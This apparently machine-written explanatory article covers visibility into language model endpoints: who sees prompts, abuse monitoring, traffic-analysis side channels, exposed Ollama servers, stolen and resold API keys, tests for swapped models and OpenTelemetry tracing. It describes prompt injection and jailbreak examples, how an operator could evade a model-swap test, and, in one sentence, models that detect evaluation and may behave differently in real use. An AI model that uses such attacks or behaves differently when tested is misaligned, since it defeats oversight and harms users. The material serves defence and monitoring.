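# Visibility into language model endpoints and the monitoring of prompts and outputs

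## What a model endpoint is and who can see its traffic

A model endpoint is the network address at which a deployed language model accepts requests and returns outputs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through endpoints, and many chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service bots work by sending text to one. The provider is the company that offers the model through an endpoint. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product or internal tool on the model. A cloud company may own the machines between them, and the text also crosses networks that none of these parties own. Each party sees a different part of the traffic, which limits the abuse or faults it could notice.

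### One request, from a bank's customer to the model and back

Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant in her bank's app why a shop in Lisbon refused her card last night. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model run in a loop that can call tools and act on their results. The bank's own software runs the loop. It first assembles a prompt, which is the full input for one call to the model. The customer's question is a small part of the prompt. The bank puts a system prompt first, with standing instructions such as "never discuss another customer's account", then descriptions of the tools the model can request, then the earlier messages of the session, which is one continuous conversation. The model usually retains nothing between calls, so the agent sends the conversation again each time.

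The customer does not see this added text, but the bank would be unwise to count on it staying hidden, because users sometimes get a model to repeat its hidden instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises designers to assume that an outsider can recover a system prompt and to keep secrets out of it.

The bank sends all its model requests through a gateway, a server that relays them so that the bank can control and log them in one place. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption of the web, protects text only between the two ends of a connection, and the gateway is one of those ends. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway ends the agent's encrypted session and opens a second one to the model. For the length of the request, the gateway holds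 the prompt, the tool results and any passwords in the traffic as plain text. It also replaces the key it issued to the agent with the key to the bank's own account, which the seller of the model uses for billing and setting limits. Requests from all the bank's customers therefore arrive under one account, and the account details can't be used to tell them apart.

If the bank rents its gateway instead of running it itself, another party can read and even alter all the traffic. Xie and colleagues show that a dishonest operator could rewrite a command on its way back to the agent without the agent being able to tell. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a provider's promise to delete prompts does not bind the relay in front of it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, keeps metadata (facts about a request other than its text) and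 stores the text only if the customer opts in. Xie and colleagues built a relay that handles the text inside a sealed region of the processor that the operator cannot access, but the operator still learns the length of each prompt and reply, the timing, the account and the provider.

An outsider who can record network traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, cannot decrypt it but can sometimes infer a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted data. Models produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send the tokens as they appear. Encryption hides the text but leaves its length almost unchanged. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to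 recognize the money laundering conversations using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For 17 of the models, they projected that if there were one such conversation for every 10,000 others, an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20% of them with no false alarms.

That projection extrapolates from a much smaller test that covered one topic and single questions. OpenAI and Microsoft have since padded their streamed replies with filler of random length. On one Microsoft-hosted model, the padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, on a scale where 100% is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical with current techniques.

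A later study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), tried to identify more than topics from 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Its classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time and the right kind of prompt, out of six, 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 17%. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, and the classifier only had to choose among labels it had trained on. The researchers also assumed that an eavesdropper can correctly split the recording into separate conversations. That seems fair for someone monitoring the customer's phone traffic, but much less so between the bank and the model, where thousands of customers' requests leave from the same gateway. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) also notes that this sort of traffic analysis does not tie its guesses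 to a particular program or user.

The bank in this example buys its model through Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses to rent out models from several companies. The bank's request does not go to the company that made the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the maker's software into accounts that AWS staff run, and the maker has no access to those accounts, their logs, or customers' prompts and outputs.

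AWS's machines therefore process the whole text. Whether a person at AWS may look at it depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5.2, so a customer who wants that model must let AWS keep the text for a time and review it. Anthropic never receives the text. AWS keeps nothing from requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

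If the bank had bought the same company's models through Microsoft, different parties could have read its prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes deployments in which the model runs on Microsoft's machines, while Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs and reviews those its safety systems flag. If the bank bought directly from a provider, there might be no separate cloud company to consider. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. These arrangements also change quickly. In June 2026, AWS listed a setting that let it share customers' text with providers, and required it for certain models. By November, AWS had stopped using the setting and shared no text.

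A bank can avoid both the cloud host and the provider by downloading a model with public weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and running its own endpoint. The model's maker then sees none of the prompts or outputs.

A model's output is whatever it returns. Here the first output is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, in this case to fetch the last ten transactions on the customer's card. The model cannot fetch them itself, so the bank's software does this and sends the result back in a second, longer prompt. Anyone who can read the text at the endpoint can now see those ten transactions, which were not in the customer's question. But they see only the results that the software sends back, so if a tool also changed a record inside the bank, the traffic may not show it. If the tool belongs to an outside company, that company also receives the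 inputs and follows its own rules on what to keep.

The second output is the answer: the bank's fraud filter stopped the payment, and she can approve it in the app. It passes back through the gateway to her phone and is all she sees of the exchange.

The table shows who can read each part. "Yes" means the text or fact is on that party's machines in readable form, whether or not its staff are allowed to open it.

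| Part of the traffic | Customer (end user) | Bank (deployer) | Cloud host that runs the model | Provider, if a cloud host runs the model | Provider, if it runs the model itself | Outsider on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, but can sometimes guess the topic |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | No, unless the model leaks them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
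| Tool calls and their results | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What a tool did inside the bank | No | Yes | Only what the agent reports | No | Only what the agent reports | No |
| Who the customer is | Yes | Yes | Only if the text or a label names her | No | Only if the text or a label names her | Her network address, on her side of the bank |
| Account, time, model and token count | No | Yes | Yes | Only what the host passes on | Yes | Times and sizes; can sometimes guess the model |

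### Endpoint visibility

Endpoint visibility is what a given party can observe about an endpoint's existence, users and traffic, and for how long. A claim that somebody "can see" the traffic is incomplete unless it specifies who can see it, which part they can see, and for how long.

A provider can process a customer's text and be unable to recover it afterward. Suppose a provider serves the bank directly under zero data retention (ZDR), meaning it does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them. Its machines hold the full text for the second or so that a request takes, and software can act on the text during that time. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the terms for the company's most capable models, states that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, even for customers with ZDR. A minute later, the provider could not say what the bank asked, though it would still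 know that the bank's account had sent a request and roughly how long the request was.

A provider can also keep a classifier's score after deleting the conversation it scored. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, the company can no longer use it to check whether the classifier was right.

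Keeping the full text of a request for one second is enough to catch one that is plainly dangerous, but it is little help against a person who spreads the work over a week. Anthropic says it keeps these models' traffic by default because some misuse shows only across many requests. Metadata kept for seven years can reveal patterns over time, such as an account tripling its use one weekend, but without the content of the requests it could remain unclear whether the cause was a thief or a marketing campaign.

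The breadth of each party's view also matters. The bank sees its own customers in full but not those of other deployers, while a provider that runs its own endpoints sees many deployers' accounts but very little about the people behind them.

### Seeing, monitoring, blocking and testing

Visibility makes monitoring possible, but monitoring also requires examining the traffic, automatically or by people, for signs of abuse, faults or anomalies. A bank that logs every prompt but never examines the log has complete visibility and no monitoring. Different companies can handle the logging and the monitoring. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the bank Wells Fargo describes a scheme in which the bank keeps the logs under its own encryption keys and Anthropic operates the detection.

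Blocking means stopping a request or withholding an output. Monitoring often leads to blocking, but either can happen without the other. An overnight check can find a fraudster's prompts too late to block the answers, which were sent the day before. Amazon Bedrock rejects any request to Claude Fable 5.2 from an account whose owner has set it to retain no data, regardless of what the prompt contains.

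Much security monitoring looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the bank's assistant could face both. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a customer's message might ask the assistant to play a character in a novel who explains, with full working examples, how to write a convincing phishing email. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, which the model follows as if its user had given it. A fraudster could register a shop under a name that contains the words "tell the customer to call this number". When the name appears among a customer's card transactions, the model could treat it as an instruction and give her the fraudster's phone number in her bank's app. She would not see the text that caused this, but the bank and whoever ran the model could. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call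 this form "indirect" because they also count instructions that an attacker types in directly as prompt injections, and they note that one attack can be both an injection and a jailbreak.

Testing a model before release requires no visibility into real traffic, because testers write their own prompts, including jailbreaks, and study how the model responds. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), argues that this cannot replace monitoring the model in use. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs on different days, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

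### Abuse monitoring among the other kinds

The NIST report is useful here for another reason, which is that people use the word "monitoring" for a good many activities unrelated to abuse. Rao and colleagues count any measurement of an AI system after it goes into operation, and they sort these measurements into six categories. For the bank's assistant they might look like this:

- *Functionality*: whether its answers about card refusals are still correct after a model update.
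- *Operational*: whether the service is up, and how quickly it replies.
- *Human factors*: whether customers understand the answers and how they come to rely on them.
- *Security*: whether anyone is attacking or misusing it.
- *Compliance*: whether it keeps to banking law, the bank's own rules and the provider's terms of use.
- *Large-scale impacts*: whether assistants of this kind leave people better or worse off.

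Abuse monitoring falls under two of these categories. The report puts misuse under security and violations of a provider's terms of service under compliance, and the same phishing request would count as both. The categories also draw on much of the same traffic. But a bank may keep excellent uptime records that don't help in an abuse case, because tracking response times doesn't require recording prompts.

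The study drew on opinion and published literature. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and drafted its categories from them, partly by asking three language models to propose a classification. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside specialists and one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, although its figures for the three events (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in mid-2025, but it does not measure how common each difficulty was, and it predates the 2026 arrangements described above.

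The difficulty they found was largely the split that the bank's request illustrates. One paper in the review observed that developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information. Another noted that a developer learns how people use its model only if a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and then shares what it learns. Attendees saw few incentives to share this information and no settled way to do so. Some obstacles are legal, since activity logs may contain personal data and contracts with business customers may forbid disclosure. Even a single organisation has trouble combining its own logs when a system is spread over many machines.

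They also wanted standards for what to measure and how to respond. One attendee said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Others said that many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service, that monitoring is expensive, and that customers may not pay for it. Attendees repeatedly raised the question of who should do the monitoring, which the report leaves open.

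Some attendees did not yet know which endpoints their staff were sending text to. These staff had approved AI tools at work but used personal accounts anyway, on devices the employer did not manage.

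## Finding the endpoints in use and the people using them

Staff's personal accounts are only the simplest way for a company to lose track of its endpoints. Suppose the bank wants to list every model that receives its text. The customer assistant is easy to find because the bank built a gateway for it, but other traffic bypasses that gateway. An analyst pastes spreadsheets into a chatbot she pays for herself. The bank's recruiting software gained a "summarise this CV" button in its last update, and the software company now forwards each CV to a model the bank never chose. In the spring, a developer rented a cloud machine to try a free model, then moved to another team and left the machine running.

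Staff now also build their own AI tools, and some of these end up on the public internet. The head of Censys, a company that scans the internet and catalogues the systems it finds, says in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before this began. Censys counted nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 the previous October. The most common product was n8n, a program that connects agents to other applications, with nearly 114,000 copies. These figures don't measure unapproved use, since an outsider can't tell which tools a company's IT department approved, and they don't establish that an attacker could get into the systems.

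### Model servers open to the internet

Outsiders can count the developer's forgotten server if it is open to the internet. Many such servers run Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. A fresh installation accepts requests only from the machine it runs on and requires no password. A developer who wants to reach it from a laptop can change one setting or install Ollama through Docker, a popular system for packaging software, whose standard recipe for Ollama opens it to other machines. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not protect the Docker installation, because Docker routes traffic around it. Anyone who finds the server's address can then use its models, copy them or install new ones.

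Ollama shares this with other AI serving software. *InferD* (2026) describes a pattern in which the makers of such software assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. It cites a study that found missing passwords and encryption to be widespread among 320,102 publicly reachable model services running 15 different programs.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count of Ollama servers. They scanned Ollama's default port on every public IPv4 address daily from February 2025 to February 2026, except for three days when the scans failed. They requested the list of models and the software version from each server that responded, and sent no prompts. Over the year 152,137 addresses responded, but only 16,059 did so on the last day. Of all the addresses seen that year, about a quarter responded on only one day and roughly one in ten on 90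 days or more, with a median of five days.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 exposed Ollama servers over 293 days, a total The Hacker News reported in *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026). The total is cumulative, and 36% of the servers appeared only once. Far fewer are open at any one moment, and a machine whose address changes can be counted several times.

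The two studies seem to disagree about where the servers are. SentinelLABS placed 56% of them on the networks of telecom companies, which include home connections, while Xu and colleagues found cloud and hosting companies at the top of their list. Different counting methods probably explain much of this difference. SentinelLABS counted each server once, whereas Xu and colleagues weighted each address by the number of days it answered, so a home computer that is online only intermittently adds little to their total. Neither could identify all the owners, and 57% of the addresses that Xu and colleagues found had no registered name that might hint at who ran them.

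The short lifetimes are a problem for the bank. Checking its own addresses once a quarter gives it about a one-in-eighteen chance of catching a server that is up for five days. Scans like these also miss servers on unusual ports, on the newer IPv6 addresses, or behind a firewall. A forgotten server open to all the bank's staff but not to outsiders appears in none of these counts.

A server that lists its models will not necessarily run them for a stranger. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes the wider search this was part of, which started from public logs of web encryption certificates. Intruder also found agent-building tools that their owners evidently thought were internal, including one that showed any visitor the entire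 logic of a company's chatbot.

Strangers find these servers. On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers and read their model lists. According to Cornelißen, 4,209 of the lists (54.8%) contained signs of outside access. Visitors had installed models with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", and some names included the server's own address. Other visitors had made the server fetch a model from an address they controlled, which shows the visitor that the server accepts commands and can make outbound connections. Some markers from June were still there in November. A list without such signs is less conclusive, because a visitor can delete entries as easily as create them.

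Researchers learn more about the visitors from decoys, which are servers that look carelessly configured and record everything that reaches them. Matt Lenhard's company, which sells fraud detection, put 14 of them online in late October 2026. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, with the first malicious request arriving within five hours. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request to generate anything. Most requests were for information such as model lists and version numbers. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoys that ran for 84 days and also drew mostly automated reconnaissance, along with some real attacks, including attempts to install cryptocurrency miners.

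### Building an inventory from inside

A company can look for endpoints in records that outsiders don't have. Each kind of record has its own gaps.

| Where to look | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Names of outside services that devices on the company network connect to | Phones on mobile data; models behind a software supplier's own servers; whether an account is personal or the company's |
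| Gateway logs | Who called which model, when and at what cost, often with the text | Every request that takes another route |
| Cloud inventories | Machines and model services in the company's own cloud accounts | Accounts that staff opened themselves; what a rented machine is running, unless someone looks inside |
| Billing records | Subscriptions and paid model use, including purchases IT never heard of | Free services; models included in the price of other software |
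| Software on staff devices | Coding agents, browser extensions, models running locally | Private devices; chatbots that staff open in an ordinary browser tab, unless the tool also records browsing |

In *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, Soto calls the gateway a chokepoint that all model requests pass through. Soto writes for Splunk, which sells software for searching gateway logs. The description is accurate only if the company using the gateway closes the other routes to the models. The bank could block direct connections to well-known model services from its offices, but the analyst could still reach them by phone over a mobile network.

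The records have different gaps, so comparing two often shows what one alone would not. If the accounts department pays an AI company that never appears in the gateway logs, somebody is using that company's models without going through the gateway. The CV button is the hardest case, since the bank's network log shows only a connection to its usual recruiting software. The bank would have to ask the supplier or read the contract.

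Finding the people using an endpoint depends mainly on how the company hands out keys, the secret strings that software sends to identify itself. If each employee and program has a separate key for the gateway, the company can use the gateway's log to connect a request with one of them. If ten developers share a key, their requests appear in the log as coming from a single user.

### What encrypted traffic still gives away

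Network logs can show which services are in use even when the traffic is encrypted. A device usually looks up a service by name before connecting, and often sends the name again, unencrypted, as it opens the connection. The company can therefore see that a laptop contacted a chatbot, when it did so, and how much data went each way. To read the text, the company has to decrypt the traffic, which it can arrange on devices it manages.

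An eavesdropper can also guess a conversation's topic from the sizes of the encrypted pieces. McDonald and Bar Or's *Whisper Leak* attack picked out conversations about money laundering this way. An eleven-letter token takes about six more bytes to send than a five-letter one. A reply becomes a sequence of such sizes, with pauses between them, and replies on the same topic tend to have similar sequences. To check that their classifiers had not just memorised particular questions, McDonald and Bar Or left 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training and tested the classifiers on those. Sizes were usually more useful than pauses. On Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone.

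The attack becomes less precise when the eavesdropper tries to catch more conversations. The projection of no false alarms for 17 models assumed an eavesdropper who caught only a fifth of the target conversations. Catching half of them without false alarms was possible for only eight models. For OpenAI's o1-mini, about nine in ten of the conversations flagged at that catch rate would be false alarms.

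Even the projection that the attack would catch a fifth of target conversations rests on fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations per model. Finding no false alarms in a sample of that size is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while the attack would have a one-in-five chance of catching the single real target. The attack can clearly detect the topic, but it is much less certain that it could pick one person out of a country's traffic.

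McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to change anything and others never replied. The figures for the 28 models all predate the fixes.

Random padding, which OpenAI and Microsoft chose, was one of three defences the researchers tried. Another was to send several tokens at once. Groups of five protected most models well, but the attack's score on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and the researchers could not explain why. The third was to mix in fake pieces of data, which lowered the score on the same model from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic.

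### Stolen and resold keys

A provider can check that a customer's key is valid and the account is in good standing, but a stolen key passes both checks. The provider's billing system therefore attributes any use of the stolen key to the customer it was issued to.

Thieves find keys in code that developers have published by mistake, in badly protected file shares and on infected computers. They can also steal session tokens, the small files that keep a browser signed in. A thief who has one needs neither the password nor the code from the owner's phone. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data released on Telegram in August 2026 from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, and found thousands of session tokens that still worked.

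Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market of "transfer stations", many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. The reseller runs a relay that holds a pool of keys and switches between them. Buyers pay the reseller for credits and send their prompts to the relay, which forwards them to the provider under somebody else's key. Many buyers are developers who want a lower price or live where the provider doesn't offer its models. The provider sees a paying account with heavy use, and only the reseller has a record of the buyers.

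In 2026 Unit 42 described cases in which attackers connected an accidentally exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges came to nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped it. Unit 42 doesn't name the victims, and its parent company sells protection against this kind of theft. Still, such large sums are easy to explain, because many providers set no limit on account usage and bill at the end of a cycle, so the owner may not hear about the theft until weeks later. Victims are unlikely to get the money back.

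Another case involved servers as well as keys. In January 2026, according to The Hacker News, Pillar Security described an operation that scanned the internet for open model servers, tested the quality of their answers, and sold discounted access through a site called silver.inc. Pillar Security traced the operation to someone using the name Hecker. Sysdig, another security company, adds that the sellers used Telegram and Discord and took payment by PayPal and cryptocurrency.

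An owner who checks how a key is used can notice misuse in several ways. The key for the bank's card assistant normally calls one mid-priced model from one network address, mostly during the day. A reseller's customers might request the most expensive model available, at three in the morning, from several countries. Soto lists unusual hours, heavy token use and unexpected models among the things gateway logs can reveal.

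A thief who has the provider's key can send requests straight to the provider. These requests are missing from the gateway log but still count in the provider's usage figures. If the provider charges the bank for 40 million tokens and the gateway forwarded only 12 million, someone else used the other 28 million, or a team at the bank is bypassing the gateway. A thief who takes over a developer's whole account can also remove the spending limit and turn off the alerts and logs. Unit 42 recommends spending limits, short-lived keys, and restrictions on the networks a key works from. The network restriction would block most resale even if nobody noticed the theft.

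The owner of a hijacked model server may get no bill that would reveal the misuse. Sysdig describes an attacker in 2026 who found an open Ollama server and had an attack tool use it as its model. The server had no usage quota and generated no invoice, though the owner paid for the electricity and had a slower machine. Some open servers could still produce a bill, because Rapid7 found that 79% of them listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use that account through the server. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so the number of servers signed in is unknown.

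### Testing whether an endpoint serves the advertised model

Customers who pay for a particular model can't rely on the model name attached to the text they receive, because whoever runs the endpoint writes that name. On the open servers that Rapid7 examined, 1,190 entries or servers carried the names of GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, none of which the public can download.

 They were presumably small models that someone had renamed.

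Relays have a financial incentive to swap in cheaper models. *KBF* (2026), which proposes one test for such swaps, used 16 commercial endpoints whose prices in March 2026 ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens. A relay that charged the top price but sent prompts to the cheapest model would keep 99% of the input fee. It could also make the swap on only some requests, which is harder to detect.

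*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) sets the problem up as a statistical test. Call the pattern of answers from the real model P and the pattern from the substitute R. If the endpoint swaps in the substitute for a fraction ε of requests, the customer receives the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εR

and the test has to decide whether ε is zero. A simplified version with invented numbers would go like this:

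1. The bank gets access to the real model from a source it trusts, such as the company that made it.
2. It looks for a question that separates the candidates. Suppose the real model gives a certain answer 90% of the time, and the likely substitute gives it 20% of the time.
3. It decides how often it is willing to accuse an honest endpoint. In 100 tries, the real model will give that answer 82 times or fewer only about 1% of the time, so the bank will raise an alarm at 82 or below.
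4. It asks the suspect endpoint the question 100 times, scattered among ordinary requests, and counts. Suppose the count is 69.
5. That is well below 82, so the bank raises the alarm. It can also estimate the fraction swapped: (90 − 69) / (90 − 20) = 0.3, or 30%.

This test would almost never miss an endpoint that swapped 30% of requests. It would catch one that swapped 5% only about one time in eight, and the bank would need around 1,000 requests to raise that to seven in eight. The calculation assumes independent answers, so an endpoint that stores an answer and repeats it would make the result unreliable. An operator that recognised the test question could also evade the test by sending the question to the real model every time.

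Deciding what counts as a swap is harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts quantised copies as swaps. In these, the operator stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, which a customer might or might not mind. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an honest host may run the right model differently from the tester, so a tester who uses a single reference copy can mistake an ordinary technical choice for fraud. It therefore requires that a test flag each honest endpoint no more than 10% of the time. Even then, an audit of 50 honest endpoints could flag five of them, so a single flag is a reason to test again before accusing anyone.

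A test of this kind cannot show where the prompts went. To find out, researchers at the security company Dragos planted fake passwords, keys and web addresses in nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each was unique, so any attempt to use one meant that somebody had seen that prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the results pointed to exposed data at three or more AI providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred fake Amazon cloud keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Several resellers on a model marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some prompts sent to American providers went on to Chinese AI organisations, and someone opened one of the planted addresses months after the only request that contained it. The method detects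 a copied prompt only when somebody uses the planted information, so an endpoint with no detections may still have kept every prompt.

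## What is recorded about each request

The bank, its cloud host and a provider may each deliberately keep a record of the same request, so a stored prompt is not necessarily a leak. These records contain different information.

A log is a dated list of events that a system writes as they happen. The simplest endpoint log has one entry per request. This works badly for agents, because an agent may call the model a dozen times to answer one question, and those entries end up scattered among other customers' entries. A trace is the linked record of all steps in one task, including model calls and tool calls. Each timed step is called a span. Every span carries the identifiers of its trace and of the step that started it, so an investigator can put the steps back in order.

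### A short agent run as a trace

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's assistant on December 3: "Please raise my card limit to €3,000, I'm away for two weeks." The resulting trace might look like this invented example.

| Step (span) | Start | Length | Metadata | Text, if the bank captures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 14:02:07.0 | 9.4 s | Agent "card-assistant", version 2.3.1; conversation c-8817 | None of its own |
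| Document search | 14:02:07.1 | 0.1 s | Found document "travel-limits", relevance score 0.91 | The search query: "temporary card limit abroad" |
| Model call | 14:02:07.3 | 1.6 s | Claude Opus 4.8; 2,140 tokens in, 46 out; stopped to call a tool | The full prompt; a request to run "set_card_limit" with limit 3000, days 14 |
| Approval | 14:02:09.0 | 5.2 s | Customer approved in the app | "Raise limit to €3,000 until December 17?" |
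| Tool call | 14:02:14.3 | 0.3 s | Tool "set_card_limit"; no error | Limit 3000, days 14; result: limit changed |
| Model call | 14:02:14.7 | 1.6 s | Claude Opus 4.8; 2,231 tokens in, 38 out; finished normally | The longer prompt; "Your limit is €3,000 until December 17." |

Without the last column, the bank would know that its agent changed a card limit, which model the agent used and how long everything took, but not what the customer asked for or what the new limit was.

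### The OpenTelemetry fields

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for logs and traces, so that one tool can search records from different makers' programs. Its conventions for generative AI give each fact about a model call a fixed name, such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the requested model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also specifies whether software must fill in each field.

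| What the field holds | Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation; name of the provider | Metadata | Required |
| Model requested; conversation identifier; type of error | Metadata | Required where it exists |
| Model that answered; token counts; why the output stopped; settings such as temperature, which controls randomness | Metadata | Recommended |
| Input messages; output messages; system instructions; tool descriptions | Content | Opt-in |

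By default, software that follows the conventions records metadata and leaves out the text of prompts and answers. According to Greptime (2026), a database company's guide to the conventions, adding one line of code to a Python program that calls OpenAI's models produces the spans, but the developer has to turn on the capture of prompts and answers separately. A developer who does so may also be able to filter or shorten the messages.

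A longer list of fields, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, covers the other steps of an agent's run. It includes the identifiers and relevance scores of retrieved documents, the arguments and results of tool calls, the agent's version, and the number of tokens a model used for reasoning before it answered. OpenTelemetry warns that search queries, tool arguments and tool results may contain sensitive information. Metadata can be sensitive too, since a document identifier such as "bankruptcy-options" reveals the subject of a customer's question.

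Some of the metadata may be wrong or missing. The recording software infers the provider's name, which can be wrong because many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's. The software records a conversation identifier only if one is readily available. The bank's agent keeps its own conversation history, so the bank's developers would probably have to add the identifier themselves.

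The names are also still changing. The conventions now have their own repository, which TrueFoundry found was still marked "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. The field for the provider's name has changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells makers of older recording software to keep producing the old names unless a user switches to the new ones. Two teams at the bank could easily be using different names for the same information, and a search for one name would miss the other team's requests.

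### What a cloud host records

The log in Amazon Bedrock, the service through which the bank rents its model, has nearly the opposite defaults. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the log is off until the customer turns it on. It then collects full requests and responses along with the metadata. The customer can choose whether to log text, images, video or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but the choice applies to every model that handles that kind of data. The log is stored in the bank's own AWS account.

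Each entry contains the time, the account, the region, the model, a request identifier, token counts, and the bodies of the request and response. Bedrock adds the caller's identity, which for the bank is the gateway's rather than the customer's. The bank itself can fill in only one field, an optional set of tags.

The entry has no field that links the calls of one task. In the example above, Bedrock would write a separate entry for each of the two model calls. The tool call would appear as a request at the end of the first entry and as a result inside the second. The document search and the approval would appear only if the bank's software had copied them into the prompt. The bank can match Bedrock's entries to its own trace by putting its trace identifier in the tags.

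The log also has gaps that an investigator could mistake for an absence of traffic. AWS logs only calls to Bedrock's `bedrock-runtime` endpoint, so identical calls to another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, leave no entry. Bodies over 100 KB go into separate files in Amazon's S3 storage, with a reference in the log entry. An agent that resends its whole conversation at every step can reach that size (very roughly 25,000 tokens of English), so the longest and most complicated runs are the most likely to have their text stored separately.

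### Why a prompt and an answer are too little for an agent

Suppose the customer comes home and finds that her limit is €30,000. Her message and the assistant's final answer both mention €3,000, so neither shows the error. The arguments the model passed to the tool help locate it. If they contain 30000, the model wrote the wrong number and then described its action incorrectly. If they contain 3000, the bank should check its card system.

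Other mistakes come from the retrieved document. If "travel-limits" is out of date, or somebody has hidden an instruction in it, the bank can use the document's identifier to find every other run that used it. The trace does not need to contain the document's text for this, but it does need to record which version the agent read, because the identifier alone leads to the current document, which may have been corrected since the run. OpenTelemetry calls for the identifier and the relevance score, so the bank would have to add the version.

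Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list human approval and transaction logs among the defences for agents that use tools. A useful record of an approval includes who gave it, what the screen displayed at that moment, and how long the person took. An approval that arrives in a tenth of a second probably came from a program. The OpenTelemetry list has no field for approvals, so the bank in the example would have had to design the approval span itself.

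The model's version helps explain why the same request went well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. The conventions have one field for the model the software requested and another for the exact model that responded, because a general name can start pointing to a newer model overnight. The second field proves little if the bank does not trust the endpoint. The agent's version matters too, because a developer who rewrites the system prompt can change the agent's behaviour without changing the model.

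Detector scores show whether a safeguard failed or never ran. Suppose a prompt injection classifier gave the retrieved document a score of 0.31, and the bank raises an alarm at 0.80. The classifier examined the document but missed the attack, so the bank needs a better classifier or a lower threshold. If there is no score, probably nobody connected the classifier to that step. OpenTelemetry's evaluation fields could store the result as a name, a number, a label and an explanation. The label is included because a score of 1 can be good from one evaluator and bad from another. The bank should also record the threshold and the classifier's version, or it may be unable to interpret the 0.31 a year later.

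### The three records a provider keeps

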